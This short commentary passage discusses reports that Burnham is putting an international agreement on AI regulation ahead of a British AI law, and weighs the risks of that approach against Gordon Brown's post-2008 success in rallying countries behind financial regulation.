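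*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham is putting this agreement ahead of a British AI law. That makes sense if a national law would only push development elsewhere, but Britain could spend a year negotiating and end up with neither. The Greek news site Enikos, reporting an analysis by Politico, writes that Burnham hopes to repeat Gordon Brown's success as prime minister in rallying rich countries behind stronger financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. But Brown's counterparts had just watched their banks fail, while Burnham has to win over an American government with reservations and a Chinese one with ambitions of its own before they have seen a comparable disaster.
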